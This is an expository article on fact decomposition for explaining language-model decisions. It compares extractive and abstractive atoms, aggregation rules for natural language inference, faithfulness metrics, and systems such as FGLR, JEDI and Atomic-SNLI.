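# Extractive and abstractive fact decomposition for explaining language-model decisions

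## Explaining a decision through atomic facts

Fact decomposition is a method for explaining a language model's decision about a text. A program splits the text into small facts, a model judges each fact separately, and a fixed rule combines the judgments into one answer, so a reader can see which fact determined it. The facts may be extractive, where the program marks spans of the original text, or abstractive, where a generative model writes new sentences that restate it.

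Without a breakdown into atomic facts, the reader has only a label. A model that compares a news article with a statement about a company may return "contradicted" with 97 per cent confidence, but this does not show whether the founding date, the company's name or an accident of phrasing produced the label. An editor who has to correct the statement needs to know which passage led to the decision.

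Researchers usually frame the decision as natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging a statement (the hypothesis) against a text taken as given (the premise). The three possible labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues define entailment in *PROPSEGMENT* (2022) to mean that a person who has read the premise would most likely infer that the whole hypothesis is true. Contradiction means that the premise conflicts with part of the hypothesis, and neutral means that the premise leaves part of it open. People do not always agree on the label. One sample pair in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) has a hypothesis about a happy woman in a fairy costume who holds an umbrella. Three annotators labeled the pair neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

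Ordinary NLI counts a sentence as entailed only if all of it follows from the premise, so it puts a partly supported sentence in the same class as a wholly unsupported one. Chen and colleagues compared news stories about the same event, and Wikipedia pages about the same subject. In 46 per cent of sentences, the other document supported at least some of the information, but for 74 per cent of those sentences the support was only partial.

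Other decisions have the same structure. Fact-checkers sort claims into supported, refuted and not enough information. These are the labels of the FEVER dataset, which *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adapted for research on explanations. Developers check whether a chatbot's answer is supported by its source document. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a tool for this purpose. It splits the answer into claims and compares each with passages of the source, so an auditor can trace every verdict back to a passage. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke biographies by the ChatGPT of that time into facts and found support in Wikipedia for 58 per cent of them. About 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

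The task determines which text to split. A fact-checker splits the statement being checked, since some of it may be true and some false. *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) and *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) split the premise instead. A long premise contains many facts, and most of them are irrelevant to the hypothesis.

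### One premise, split both ways

Popovič and Färber illustrate the two forms on a short premise about the Ottawa Sun, a Canadian tabloid. It covers the paper's publisher, its first appearance in 1983 under another name, its purchase in 1988 and the sale of its publisher's papers in 2015. The hypothesis is "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun in the late nineties". The correct label is contradiction, because the premise puts the purchase in 1988. Three of the facts look like this in each form:

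| Abstractive (rewritten) | Extractive (copied) |
|---|---|
| The Ottawa Sun was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988 | until it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988 |
| The Ottawa Sun is published by Sun Media | It is published by Sun Media |
| The Ottawa Sun was first published in 1983 as the "Ottawa Sunday Herald" | It was first published in 1983 as the "Ottawa Sunday Herald" |

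The rewritten fact about the purchase names the newspaper, so someone who has never seen the premise can compare it with the hypothesis and see that the dates conflict. But a model wrote that sentence, and it doesn't show which part of the premise it came from, so a careful reader has to find the original passage and compare the two. This is quick when the premise has four sentences, but readers may skip it when the premise is a forty-page contract.

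The copied version can contain only words from the premise, and it shows the reader exactly where to look there. However, the reader can't tell what "it" refers to without the earlier sentences, and "until" is left unconnected. In the premise, "until" links the first period of publication to the purchase. The rewritten list keeps both dates in separate facts but drops "until", so the link between the dates is lost.

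*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of fact-checking, says fact decomposition is popular because it allows inspection, but notes that aggressive splitting can strip context. Popovič and Färber favour copying, but concede that paraphrases are sometimes more natural or easier to interpret. They do not think current benchmarks can settle whether clarity or precision matters more, and suggest user studies for particular uses.

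### Terms

An atom is any unit that receives its own judgment. It can be a sentence, a generated fact, or a span (a continuous stretch of words in the source). Stacey and colleagues use "atomic inference" to mean judging each atom separately and deriving the overall answer from those judgments by a fixed rule.

An atomic fact is a statement that carries a single piece of information, but it is not always clear what counts as a single piece. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This claim splits into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The definition of an atomic fact doesn't specify when to stop splitting.

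A rationale is the part of an input marked as the reason for a model's answer. An extractive decomposition also marks facts that a rationale leaves out. For the Ottawa Sun verdict, a rationale would mark only the words about the 1988 purchase, while the decomposition also marks the publisher, the location and the 2015 sale, each of which is then judged separately.

The decomposer produces the atoms, and the verifier checks them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose generative model, as the decomposer and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model specialized for fact-checking, as the verifier. The verifier does not have to generate text. HallDetect uses an encoder, a model that turns text into numerical representations for classification, which is nearly twenty times smaller than the generative models that write the claims.

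Three further terms describe what can go wrong with the atoms.

A hallucination is content in a generated fact that the source does not support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. For example, a fact that dated the Ottawa Sun's purchase to 1983 would be an intrinsic hallucination, while one that described Ottawa as Canada's capital would be extrinsic because the premise does not contain that information, even though it is true. Oukelmoun and colleagues use the word factuality only for agreement with the world, not with a given source.

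Coverage is the share of the source's information that appears in at least one atom. A list of accurate atoms can still omit the fact that matters. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers check how GPT-3.5 split 700 claims from Wikipedia into subclaims. The workers judged that 97.7 per cent of the subclaims correctly presented part of the original claim, and that the subclaims together covered everything in 92.3 per cent of the claims.

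Decontextualisation means adding the context that a sentence or span needs to be understood alone. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) require the new sentence to be interpretable with no surrounding text and true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its place. In one example, they edit "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" by replacing "their" with the name of Croatia's national football team and adding that the competition is the FIFA World Cup. About 30 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences in their data could stand alone unedited. More than 60 per cent could stand alone after editing, and annotators judged that roughly a tenth depended too heavily on context to be repaired. A pilot study found news and literary text considerably harder to decontextualise than Wikipedia.

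Rewriting does not guarantee a self-contained sentence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 generated claims by hand and found one factual error and 13 claims that a reader could not interpret without the surrounding text. Some missing context is also hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which a John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a fact-checker who finds Smith opposing regulation in health care would mark it false. They therefore propose testing a claim by whether adding the missing context would change the verdict.

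### Two senses of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two relations, which causes much confusion. An atom is faithful to its source text if it contains only information from that text, while an explanation is faithful to the model if it shows what in the model's computation determined the answer.

An explanation can be faithful to the source without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. For example, a model might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains a phrase like "in the late nineties", regardless of the premise. If a separate program then highlights the words about the 1988 purchase as the reason, the explanation is faithful to the source, because those words come from the premise. It is not faithful to the model, because the words played no part in the answer. In the opposite case, a decomposer might change a digit and write that Toronto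 Sun Publishing Corporation acquired the newspaper in 1998. The verifier judges that this fact entails the hypothesis, and the rule returns entailment. The explanation is faithful to the model because it shows the fact that produced the answer, but it is not faithful to the source, where the year is 1988.

Readers can catch the altered digit by looking at the premise, but they have no such check on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, and argue that human judgment can measure only plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because nice-looking explanations would accompany correct answers,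 but the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same distinction to prose explanations, which can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting the model's computation.

So researchers test faithfulness to the model by changing the input. Let s(x) be the probability of the predicted label on the full input x, and let R be the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures:

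- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A high value means that the model depended on the marked words.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A low value means that the marked words were enough by themselves.

Both measures are reasonable, but they can disagree. Suppose that a text contains two sentences with the purchase date and that s(x) is 0.90. A rationale that marks one of those sentences may keep the probability at 0.88 on its own, which gives a good sufficiency of 0.02. Deleting that sentence may only lower the probability to 0.89, because the other sentence remains, which gives a poor comprehensiveness of 0.01. A rationale that marks every mention of the newspaper's name could do the reverse. If the probability is 0.40 without the name and 0.30 with the name alone, comprehensiveness is a good 0.50 and sufficiency a poor 0.60. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement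 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures, and a third in common use, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by the purpose of the explanation. Their case is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, giving the principal reasons for the refusal.

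Atomic inference is designed to make explanations faithful to the model. The verifier assigns each atom a definite label, and a rule derives the answer from those labels, so the atoms that triggered the rule are the ones that determined the answer. This is an advantage over highlights added afterwards, but the method still doesn't explain why the verifier found that a particular fact contradicts the hypothesis. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating any model's "inherent interpretability" as a claim to verify. Attention weights, the internal scores that show how strongly a network weighs each word, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

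### Origins

An early ancestor of the method used both copying and rewriting. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau scored summaries by comparing several of them and grouping passages with the same content into summary content units. Each unit held the copied passages and a label that an annotator wrote. In one unit about the Lockerbie bombing, all three copied passages were just "in 1991", and the label restored the missing context that the two suspects were indicted that year.

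Work on rationales developed separately. DeYoung and colleagues trace the training of text classifiers on human-marked rationales back to 2007. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) removed the need for human marking by training two networks together, one to select a few words and the other to make a prediction from those words alone. Chen and colleagues then extended marking from the decisive words to every proposition in a sentence, and collected more than 45,000 propositions. Their annotators could mark words that weren't next to each other. They needed to do this for a sentence about the Andy Warhol Museum "in his hometown, Pittsburgh", because no continuous stretch of the sentence states only that Warhol came from Pittsburgh.

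Generative models changed the practice in 2023. Kamoi and colleagues used only an instruction and six worked examples to have a model segment a sentence into individual facts. Min and colleagues applied the idea to long answers, and Stacey and colleagues used generated facts for atomic inference in their system FGLR. In *Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation* (2024), Hosseini, Gao and colleagues described extractive and abstractive segmentation as two established strands. They required generated propositions to be well formed, atomic, self-contained, supported by the text and, taken together, comprehensive. A year later, Popovič and Färber returned to extracting spans with JEDI, an encoder that marks facts in place. They hypothesized that the robustness others had credited to generated facts comes from reasoning over separate units, so copied units might work as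 well.

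## How verdicts on single facts become one decision

After the verifier labels every atom, a short rule combines the labels into one answer. The rule depends on whether the decomposer split the premise or the hypothesis. Premise atoms are pieces of evidence, while hypothesis atoms are parts of the statement that the evidence has to support.

### The two rules

When the decomposer splits the premise, the verifier compares each atom with the whole hypothesis:

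1. If any atom contradicts the hypothesis, return contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if any atom entails the hypothesis, return entailment.
3. Otherwise, return neutral.

When the decomposer splits the hypothesis, the verifier compares the whole premise with each atom:

1. If the premise contradicts any atom, return contradiction.
2. Otherwise, if the premise is neutral towards any atom, return neutral.
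3. Otherwise, the premise entails every atom, so return entailment.

FGLR, Stacey and colleagues' system built on generated facts, uses the premise rule. JEDI applies the same rule to copied spans, but also requires a verdict on the whole text to agree. The hypothesis rule comes from SLR-NLI, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind FGLR. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) describes how SLR-NLI cuts the hypothesis into spans at its noun phrases. In the paper's example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The model labels only "carrying a surfboard" neutral, and that one span makes the answer neutral.

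The last line of each rule is its default, and the defaults differ because neutral atoms affect the decision only when the hypothesis is decomposed. Most facts in a premise have nothing to do with a given hypothesis, so the premise rule ignores neutral atoms. If no atom bears on the hypothesis, the verdict is neutral. With entailment as the default, an article about football would entail any statement about tax law. In a hypothesis, every atom is part of what the statement asserts, so a single neutral atom means that part of the statement lacks support. If the verifier finds no neutral or contradicted atom, the verdict is entailment.

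Both rules can fail even with a perfect verifier. The premise rule misses a hypothesis that follows only from several facts together, and the hypothesis rule can miss a contradiction when the premise rules out only the combination of atoms. For example, the premise "Only one of the two brothers, Tom and Sam, came to the wedding" contradicts the hypothesis "Tom and Sam came to the wedding". But it contradicts neither "Tom came" nor "Sam came" on its own, so the hypothesis rule returns neutral.

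Both systems also use their rules in training to constrain the labels of atoms based on the label of the whole pair, because NLI datasets usually don't label atoms. If a pair is labelled a contradiction, FGLR's training rule requires at least one fact to contradict the hypothesis. For any other label, no fact may contradict it. The model gives each fact i a contradiction score aᵢ between 0 and 1, and training reduces (max aᵢ − y)², where y is 1 for a contradiction pair and 0 otherwise. For a contradiction pair, this pushes the highest score towards 1 without specifying which fact should have it. For other pairs, it pushes the highest score towards 0, so all the scores have to be low. After training, a score above 0.5 counts as a contradiction.

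### Both rules on the Ottawa Sun

According to the premise, Toronto Sun Publishing bought the newspaper in 1988, but the hypothesis dates the purchase to the late nineties. FGLR's generator wrote six facts from the premise. FGLR labeled the fact about the purchase a contradiction and the other five neutral, so the premise rule returned contradiction.

Stacey and colleagues also ran a standard NLI model, without special training on facts, over the same list. It labeled both the purchase and Postmedia's 2015 acquisition of the Sun Media papers as contradictions. The second label is wrong, since a sale in 2015 does not rule out another in the nineties. The final answer was still correct because the purchase alone triggered the rule, but the explanation would show a reader one true reason for the verdict and one false one.

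Under the hypothesis rule, SLR-NLI would split the hypothesis into "Toronto Sun Publishing", "acquired the Ottawa Sun" and "in the late nineties". A correct verifier would find that the premise supports the first two spans and conflicts with the third, so the answer is again contradiction. An editor can use the split premise to find the evidence and the split hypothesis to find which words to correct.

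### How errors accumulate

A rule that any single atom can trigger becomes less reliable as the number of atoms grows. Suppose that the correct answer is neutral, and that the verifier wrongly labels each atom a contradiction with probability e. If these errors are independent, the probability that at least one of m atoms triggers a false contradiction is

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the risk is 5.9 per cent for 3 atoms and 9.6 per cent for 5. At 1 per cent, it is 39.5 per cent for 50 atoms. These error rates are hypothetical, but 3 and 5 are realistic numbers of atoms. In ANLI, the adversarial NLI dataset used to test FGLR, premises have 3.0 sentences on average, and the generator wrote 4.7 facts for each premise. To keep the risk at 5.9 per cent with 5 atoms instead of 3, the verifier's error rate would have to fall from 2 to about 1.2 per cent.

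The formula assumes that the verifier's errors on different facts are independent, which is a strong assumption. Stacey and colleagues see no harm in duplicate facts, because the verifier should give the same label to facts with the same information. Errors on such facts occur together, so the overall risk is lower than the formula gives. If the verifier always erred on all facts at once, the risk would stay at e, the error rate for a single fact, however many facts there were.

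False contradictions are common. Stacey and colleagues compared the labels of individual facts with human annotations for 100 ANLI examples. Contradiction labels were correct 55 per cent of the time for the standard model and 68 per cent for FGLR. In one typical error, the standard model labelled a tennis player's ten runner-up finishes as contradicting the statement that she had won more than nine titles.

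When the hypothesis is split, errors also make entailment hard to reach, because the verifier has to label every atom as entailed. If it is right 95 per cent of the time on each atom and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right 86 per cent of the time for three atoms and 77 per cent for five.

The rules also determine when an invented fact leads to a wrong decision. The generator wrote that the Ottawa Sun's publisher was "Sun Media Toronto", although the premise says only "Sun Media". Both models labeled this fact neutral because the hypothesis is about the date of a purchase, and the premise rule ignores neutral facts, so the invention had no effect. It could have produced a false entailment if the hypothesis had been that the publisher was based in Toronto. Invented facts are more likely to cause errors when the hypothesis is split, because each one becomes an extra condition.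 If the premise doesn't support it, a correct entailment turns into neutral or contradiction.

An unnecessary neutral label may harm the final decision less than a confident mistake. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split rumours from Twitter into sub-claims and compared two verifiers. The language model Qwen3-14B labelled 15.8 per cent of the sub-claims "unverified", and a smaller graph-based network labelled 35 per cent that way. Qwen scored much higher on the sub-claims, with a macro-F1 (an accuracy score averaged over the labels) of 56.9 against 45.8. But when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, the final verdicts were almost equally good, at 59.6 and 58.4. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the network's cautious labelling. The evidence is weak, because the network's final score varied widely between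 runs (a standard deviation of 12 points) and the verdicts were combined by a language model rather than a fixed rule.

### Atomic-SNLI

*Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested the hypothesis rule on SNLI, the 2015 corpus of image captions paired with hypotheses. A specialized model split the 9,824 test hypotheses into facts, and four existing NLI models judged the facts. Huang compared the combined answers with the same models' verdicts on whole sentences. Using facts lowered each model's accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, from a range of 91.4 to 92.4 per cent on whole sentences to a range of 90.6 to 91.7 per cent.

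This small gap understates the problem because 89.2 per cent of the hypotheses contained only one fact, so there was nothing to combine. The loss is much larger for hypotheses with several facts. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a small encoder that Huang fine-tuned on the new dataset, using the strict rule and a softer alternative. It also gives the accuracy of judging whole sentences.

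| Facts in the hypothesis | Cases | Strict rule | Summed probabilities | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,767 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| 2 | 881 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 149 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 89.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 |

The strict rule failed mostly on entailment. Among hypotheses with three facts, it found every contradiction but only 6 of the 29 entailments (20.7 per cent). All six of its entailment verdicts were correct.

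The softer method adds up the probabilities of each label over all atoms and picks the label with the highest total. This prevents a single mistake from deciding the answer, but it also means that a real contradiction in one atom can be outweighed. Suppose that the verifier gives "Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the Ottawa Sun" a probability of 0.95 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, and gives "The purchase was in the late nineties" 0.03 for entailment and 0.95 for contradiction. The totals are 0.98 for entailment and 0.96 for contradiction, so the method returns entailment for a statement with the wrong date. In Huang's test, the softer method found 86.4 per cent of the contradictions among three-fact hypotheses, while the strict rule found all of them. The softer method also weakens the explanation, since every atom contributes to the answer and it may not be traceable to any single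 one.

Plain summing would work worse on a split premise, because most of its atoms are neutral. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against five retrieved sentences. The system weights the sentences by relevance and excludes their neutral probabilities, so that four unrelated sentences can't outweigh the one that supports the claim.

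Huang also built a training set of 625,281 labeled pairs for judging single facts. Facts from entailed hypotheses kept the label entailment if an existing NLI model also predicted entailment. Neutral examples included similarly worded facts from the hypotheses of other SNLI pairs, and a language model wrote many of the contradictions by changing one or two elements of an entailed fact. Because NLI models filtered these pairs, the data may contain some of those models' mistakes.

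Huang fine-tuned three small encoders on these pairs and compared them with the same encoders trained on ordinary SNLI, using summed probabilities for both. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.7 points for two facts and by 7.4 to 10.1 points for three. It fell by 12 to 24 points for four facts, but there were only 25 such cases, so a single case changes accuracy by four points. The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper gives two accuracies for the same encoder and method on three-fact hypotheses, 86.6 and 82.6 per cent. Even the higher figure is below the 89.3 per cent for whole sentences, though Huang calls fact-level and whole-sentence performance comparable for two and three facts.

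### Whether atom verdicts match the overall verdict

One reason for these losses is that a fact can be harder to judge alone. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) applied the hypothesis rule to statements about photographs. Out of 17,901 answers, judging each fact in isolation instead of the whole statement corrected 468 but made 644 correct ones wrong. When the model was given all the facts together and produced one label, accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for whole statements. But because the model then produces the final label itself, that label may not follow the rule, even if the prompt describes it.

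In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) measured how often a model's overall verdict is consistent with its verdicts on the atoms. They took 1,000 SNLI examples and had a language model split the hypotheses into atoms. Six models from 2024 then labeled each whole pair, decided which atoms followed from the hypothesis, and judged those atoms against the premise. An overall verdict counted as consistent if applying the hypothesis rule to the atom verdicts gave the same label.

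Consistency ranged from 74.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 87.9 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate model, at 89.8 per cent, but was consistent in only 84.0 per cent of cases, so higher accuracy did not always mean higher consistency. All six models were less consistent when their overall answer was wrong. Llama 3 8B's atom verdicts matched 88.2 per cent of its correct answers and 41.2 per cent of its incorrect ones, so a mismatch can be a useful warning that the answer is wrong.

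A list of atom verdicts therefore doesn't reliably explain an overall verdict that the model reached separately. Using the rule to derive the overall verdict from the atom verdicts guarantees that the two are connected, but it lowered accuracy for every model, by 2.3 to 8.5 points.

Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistent cases. In six, the model had wrongly discarded an atom. In one of these, the hypothesis said a man was riding on the sidewalk, and GPT-4o discarded the atom that mentioned the sidewalk. Every remaining atom followed from the premise, so the rule gave entailment, but the overall verdict was neutral. Other errors came from the way the atoms were written. Sentences such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich" are rare in SNLI, and splitting a hypothesis can make it unclear which person in the premise an atom refers to.

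Fixed rules also need a task in which the verdicts on the atoms determine the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger tested a second task, defeasible inference, where the model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the hypothesis is that the garbage man is sweeping up where the can spilled, and the new information is that the person is wearing a city uniform. This strongly supports the atom that the person is a garbage man but has no effect on the atom that there is a can. In other examples, the new information supports some atoms and weakens others, and the answer depends on the relative strength of these effects, which no "any atom" or "every atom" rule can express. Even the models' verdicts on the most strongly affected atoms did not determine their answers. When GPT-4o misjudged those atoms, it still got the whole example right 75.5 per cent of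 the time.

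## Abstractive decomposition, which writes facts as new sentences

In FGLR (Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning), Stacey and colleagues used GPT-3 as the abstractive decomposer. As the verifier, they trained DeBERTa-base, an encoder with fewer than 200 million parameters, on the facts GPT-3 generated.

### How FGLR learns to judge facts

GPT-3 received four worked examples, the premise and the instruction "List all the facts we explicitly know from the premise:". The prompt left out the hypothesis, so the same list of facts could be used for every hypothesis about a premise. This saved money because ANLI has several hypotheses for each premise. Generating the facts for the whole study cost about $400.

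The encoder reads each fact together with the full hypothesis, but without the other facts, and turns the pair into a list of numbers, rᵢ. Two small networks of the same design then process rᵢ, one to detect contradiction and one to detect entailment. The contradiction network gives fact i the score

aᵢ = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁rᵢ + b₁) + b₂)

Training sets W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The function tanh maps numbers to between −1 and 1, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1.

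The fact-level loss, (max aᵢ − y)², trains both kinds of score from the label of the whole pair. The target y differs between them:

| Label of the pair | Target for contradiction | Target for entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1 | none |
| Entailment | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |

Suppose three facts in a contradiction pair have contradiction scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and training reduces it by raising the highest score, 0.6. In a neutral pair, the same scores give a loss of 0.36, and training lowers the 0.6. Early in training, the highest score may belong to an irrelevant fact, perhaps because the fact mentions a different town from the hypothesis. But facts that mention a different town also occur in neutral and entailment pairs, where training pushes their scores down. Facts that really conflict with the hypothesis should occur only in contradiction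 pairs, so their scores stay high.

The instance-level loss uses all the facts at once. A further layer gives each fact a second number, Lᵢ, and the scores become attention weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁ + … + aₘ)

L = w₁L₁ + … + wₘLₘ

instance loss = (σ(W₃L + b₃) − y)²

Training minimises the two fact losses (one for contradiction, one for entailment) plus 0.9 times the two instance losses. When FGLR makes a prediction, it does not use L and applies the premise rule to the scores aᵢ alone.

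Accuracy depends almost entirely on the fact loss. Removing the instance loss lowers accuracy on ANLI only from 60.7 to 60.5 per cent, while removing the fact loss lowers it to 39.5 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. A likely reason is that, in the formulas, halving every aᵢ leaves the weights wᵢ unchanged. The instance loss can therefore train the network to score one fact above another, but not to decide whether any score should be above the threshold of 0.5.

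### When one fact is not enough

One ANLI premise describes *Aspects of Andrew Lloyd Webber*, a Marina Prior album that came out in November 1992 and peaked at number 23 in the charts. The hypothesis is "The album hit number 23 in 1992". GPT-3 lists the release date and the chart position as separate facts, and neither one alone implies the hypothesis. The premise rule requires a single fact that implies the hypothesis, so with a strict verifier it would return neutral.

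The list also leaves out the singer. Stacey and colleagues tried three ways to make such lists fuller:

| Addition to the fact list | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A second list, from a prompt with different examples | 58.6 | 59.0 |
| An extension, in which GPT-3 looks for missing facts | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| One fact written with the hypothesis in view | 60.4 | 60.7 |

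For the album, the second list adds the singer, and the extension adds both the singer and the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra. Yet across the test set, the extension and the original list both scored 58.4 per cent. Stacey and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to hallucination, though they report no count of invented facts. Their explanation is plausible, since a model that has to find missing facts may invent some when the list is already complete.

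In the third method, the generator also reads the hypothesis and writes one fact from the premise that helps to check it. In the album example, this fact contains both the release date and the chart position, so the verifier can consider them together. The fact copies a sentence from the premise word for word, so in this case the extra step only undid the splitting. Even this sentence doesn't strictly prove the hypothesis, because an album released in November could peak in January.

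The method's higher score is not entirely due to the strategy, because the extra facts came from text-davinci-003, a stronger version of GPT-3 than text-curie-001, which wrote the lists. A generator that is given the hypothesis might also repeat its wording, and the verifier would then confirm a claim that the premise does not support. Stacey and colleagues used these facts only for validation and testing, partly because of the cost and partly so that the verifier couldn't learn to guess the label from how the facts were written.

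The extra fact does not always solve the problem. In 21 per cent of the 100 validation examples that Stacey and colleagues reviewed, no single fact implied the whole hypothesis. Without the extra facts, the figure was 46 per cent. In one example, the hypothesis is that Shostakovich may have been lying about his life in his book. The relevant fact is that some people consider the book *Testimony* a fabrication, but it leaves out that Shostakovich wrote the book.

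This probably also affects what FGLR learns, because its training rule assumes that every entailment pair contains a fact that implies the hypothesis. When no such fact exists, training still raises the highest score, which trains the verifier to accept facts that only make the hypothesis likely. According to human annotations, only 24 per cent of the facts that FGLR labelled as entailing the hypothesis did so, against 44 per cent for a standard NLI model.

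Stacey and colleagues' method cannot combine several facts. They say that strong performance on ANLI does not require combining facts, but that this limitation could limit performance on other datasets.

### Facts compared with sentences

Splitting a premise into sentences takes almost no computation and cannot introduce wording errors, so generated facts are worth using only if they work better than sentences. The table gives DeBERTa-base's percentage accuracy on ANLI. "Standard" means an ordinary NLI model that judges the atoms without special training, and "trained" means a model trained with FGLR's method.

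| Atoms | Standard | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Generated facts | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| Generated facts plus one written with the hypothesis in view | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Sentences | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Whole premise, not split | 58.5 | 59.3 |

Plain generated facts do worse than sentences in both columns. FGLR has the best result, 60.7 per cent, but its lead over sentences depends on an extra fact written for the hypothesis. The sentence systems did not receive such a fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting into facts is better than splitting into sentences, or whether any system would improve if given one.

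These figures are out of date. OpenAI had withdrawn both GPT-3 models before Stacey and colleagues finished their experiments, so GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the facts for two later datasets. When they used GPT-3.5-turbo as the verifier, accuracy was only 42.8 per cent. Current models are far more capable at both tasks, so the ranking in the table may no longer hold. The system still has the practical drawback of needing a text generator for every new premise. Popovič and Färber's JEDI avoids this by marking spans.

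### Trained proposition segmentation

FGLR used a general model with a prompt to decompose text. Hosseini and colleagues instead trained models specifically to write facts, a task they call abstractive proposition segmentation. They require propositions to be grammatical, atomic, self-contained, supported by the text and, together, comprehensive. These requirements can conflict. For example, their data includes the statement that lots of things that feel good carry some kind of risk. Their model split it into two propositions, that lots of things feel good and that lots of things carry risk. Each is atomic and supported, but together they lose the point that the same things feel good and carry risk. The human annotator kept the sentence whole. Hosseini and colleagues accept both versions, depending on whether the two points matter jointly, and say that the right size of a proposition depends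 on its use.

The training data came from ROSE, a dataset of news summaries that people had split into facts. Hosseini and colleagues used an NLI model to match each fact to the sentence that supported it. They discarded a summary if any fact had no supporting sentence or any sentence had no matching fact. This left 1,923 summaries with 15,092 facts.

They then trained Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, Google's large models of the time, on these examples. The best version put markers around each sentence of the input and grouped the propositions by the sentence they restated. A reader who doubts a proposition therefore has to check only that sentence, although the grouping doesn't show which words the proposition came from.

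Large models are expensive to run on long texts, so the researchers next used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation required more varied text than ROSE, which contains only news. Gemini Ultra suggested more kinds of text, starting from examples such as shopping reviews and Reddit posts, and the researchers chose 75 kinds from the resulting list. Gemini Ultra then wrote 226,000 short texts of these kinds. The trained Gemini models split these texts into propositions, and two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, learned from the results.

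The main benefit was coverage. Hosseini and colleagues used an NLI model to measure how fully the propositions together entailed each sentence of the source. On 20 Amazon reviews, Gemini Ultra scored 53 per cent when given a prompt with ten examples, while the smaller Gemma 7B scored 99 per cent after learning from a trained version of Gemini Ultra. On 20 Reddit answers, the scores were 73 and almost 100 per cent. The samples are small, but such a large gap matters for fact-checking because claims the decomposer leaves out don't get checked.

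Google released the small models as Gemma-APS. According to Google's *Gemma-APS* page, they restate facts in full sentences with "small changes to the original text". Hosseini and colleagues warn that the models can still hallucinate.

### Decomposers of 2025 and 2026

Newer decomposers use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training favours those with the highest reward. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) presents DecModel, which is trained with rewards for complete, correct and non-repetitive facts. An automatic check found that the source supported 99.0 per cent of the facts written by the largest DecModel, which has 780 million parameters, compared with 94.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a general model about forty times larger. Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher on completeness, at 95.7 per cent against 93.7 per cent. Huang later used DecModel to split the hypotheses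 in Atomic-SNLI.

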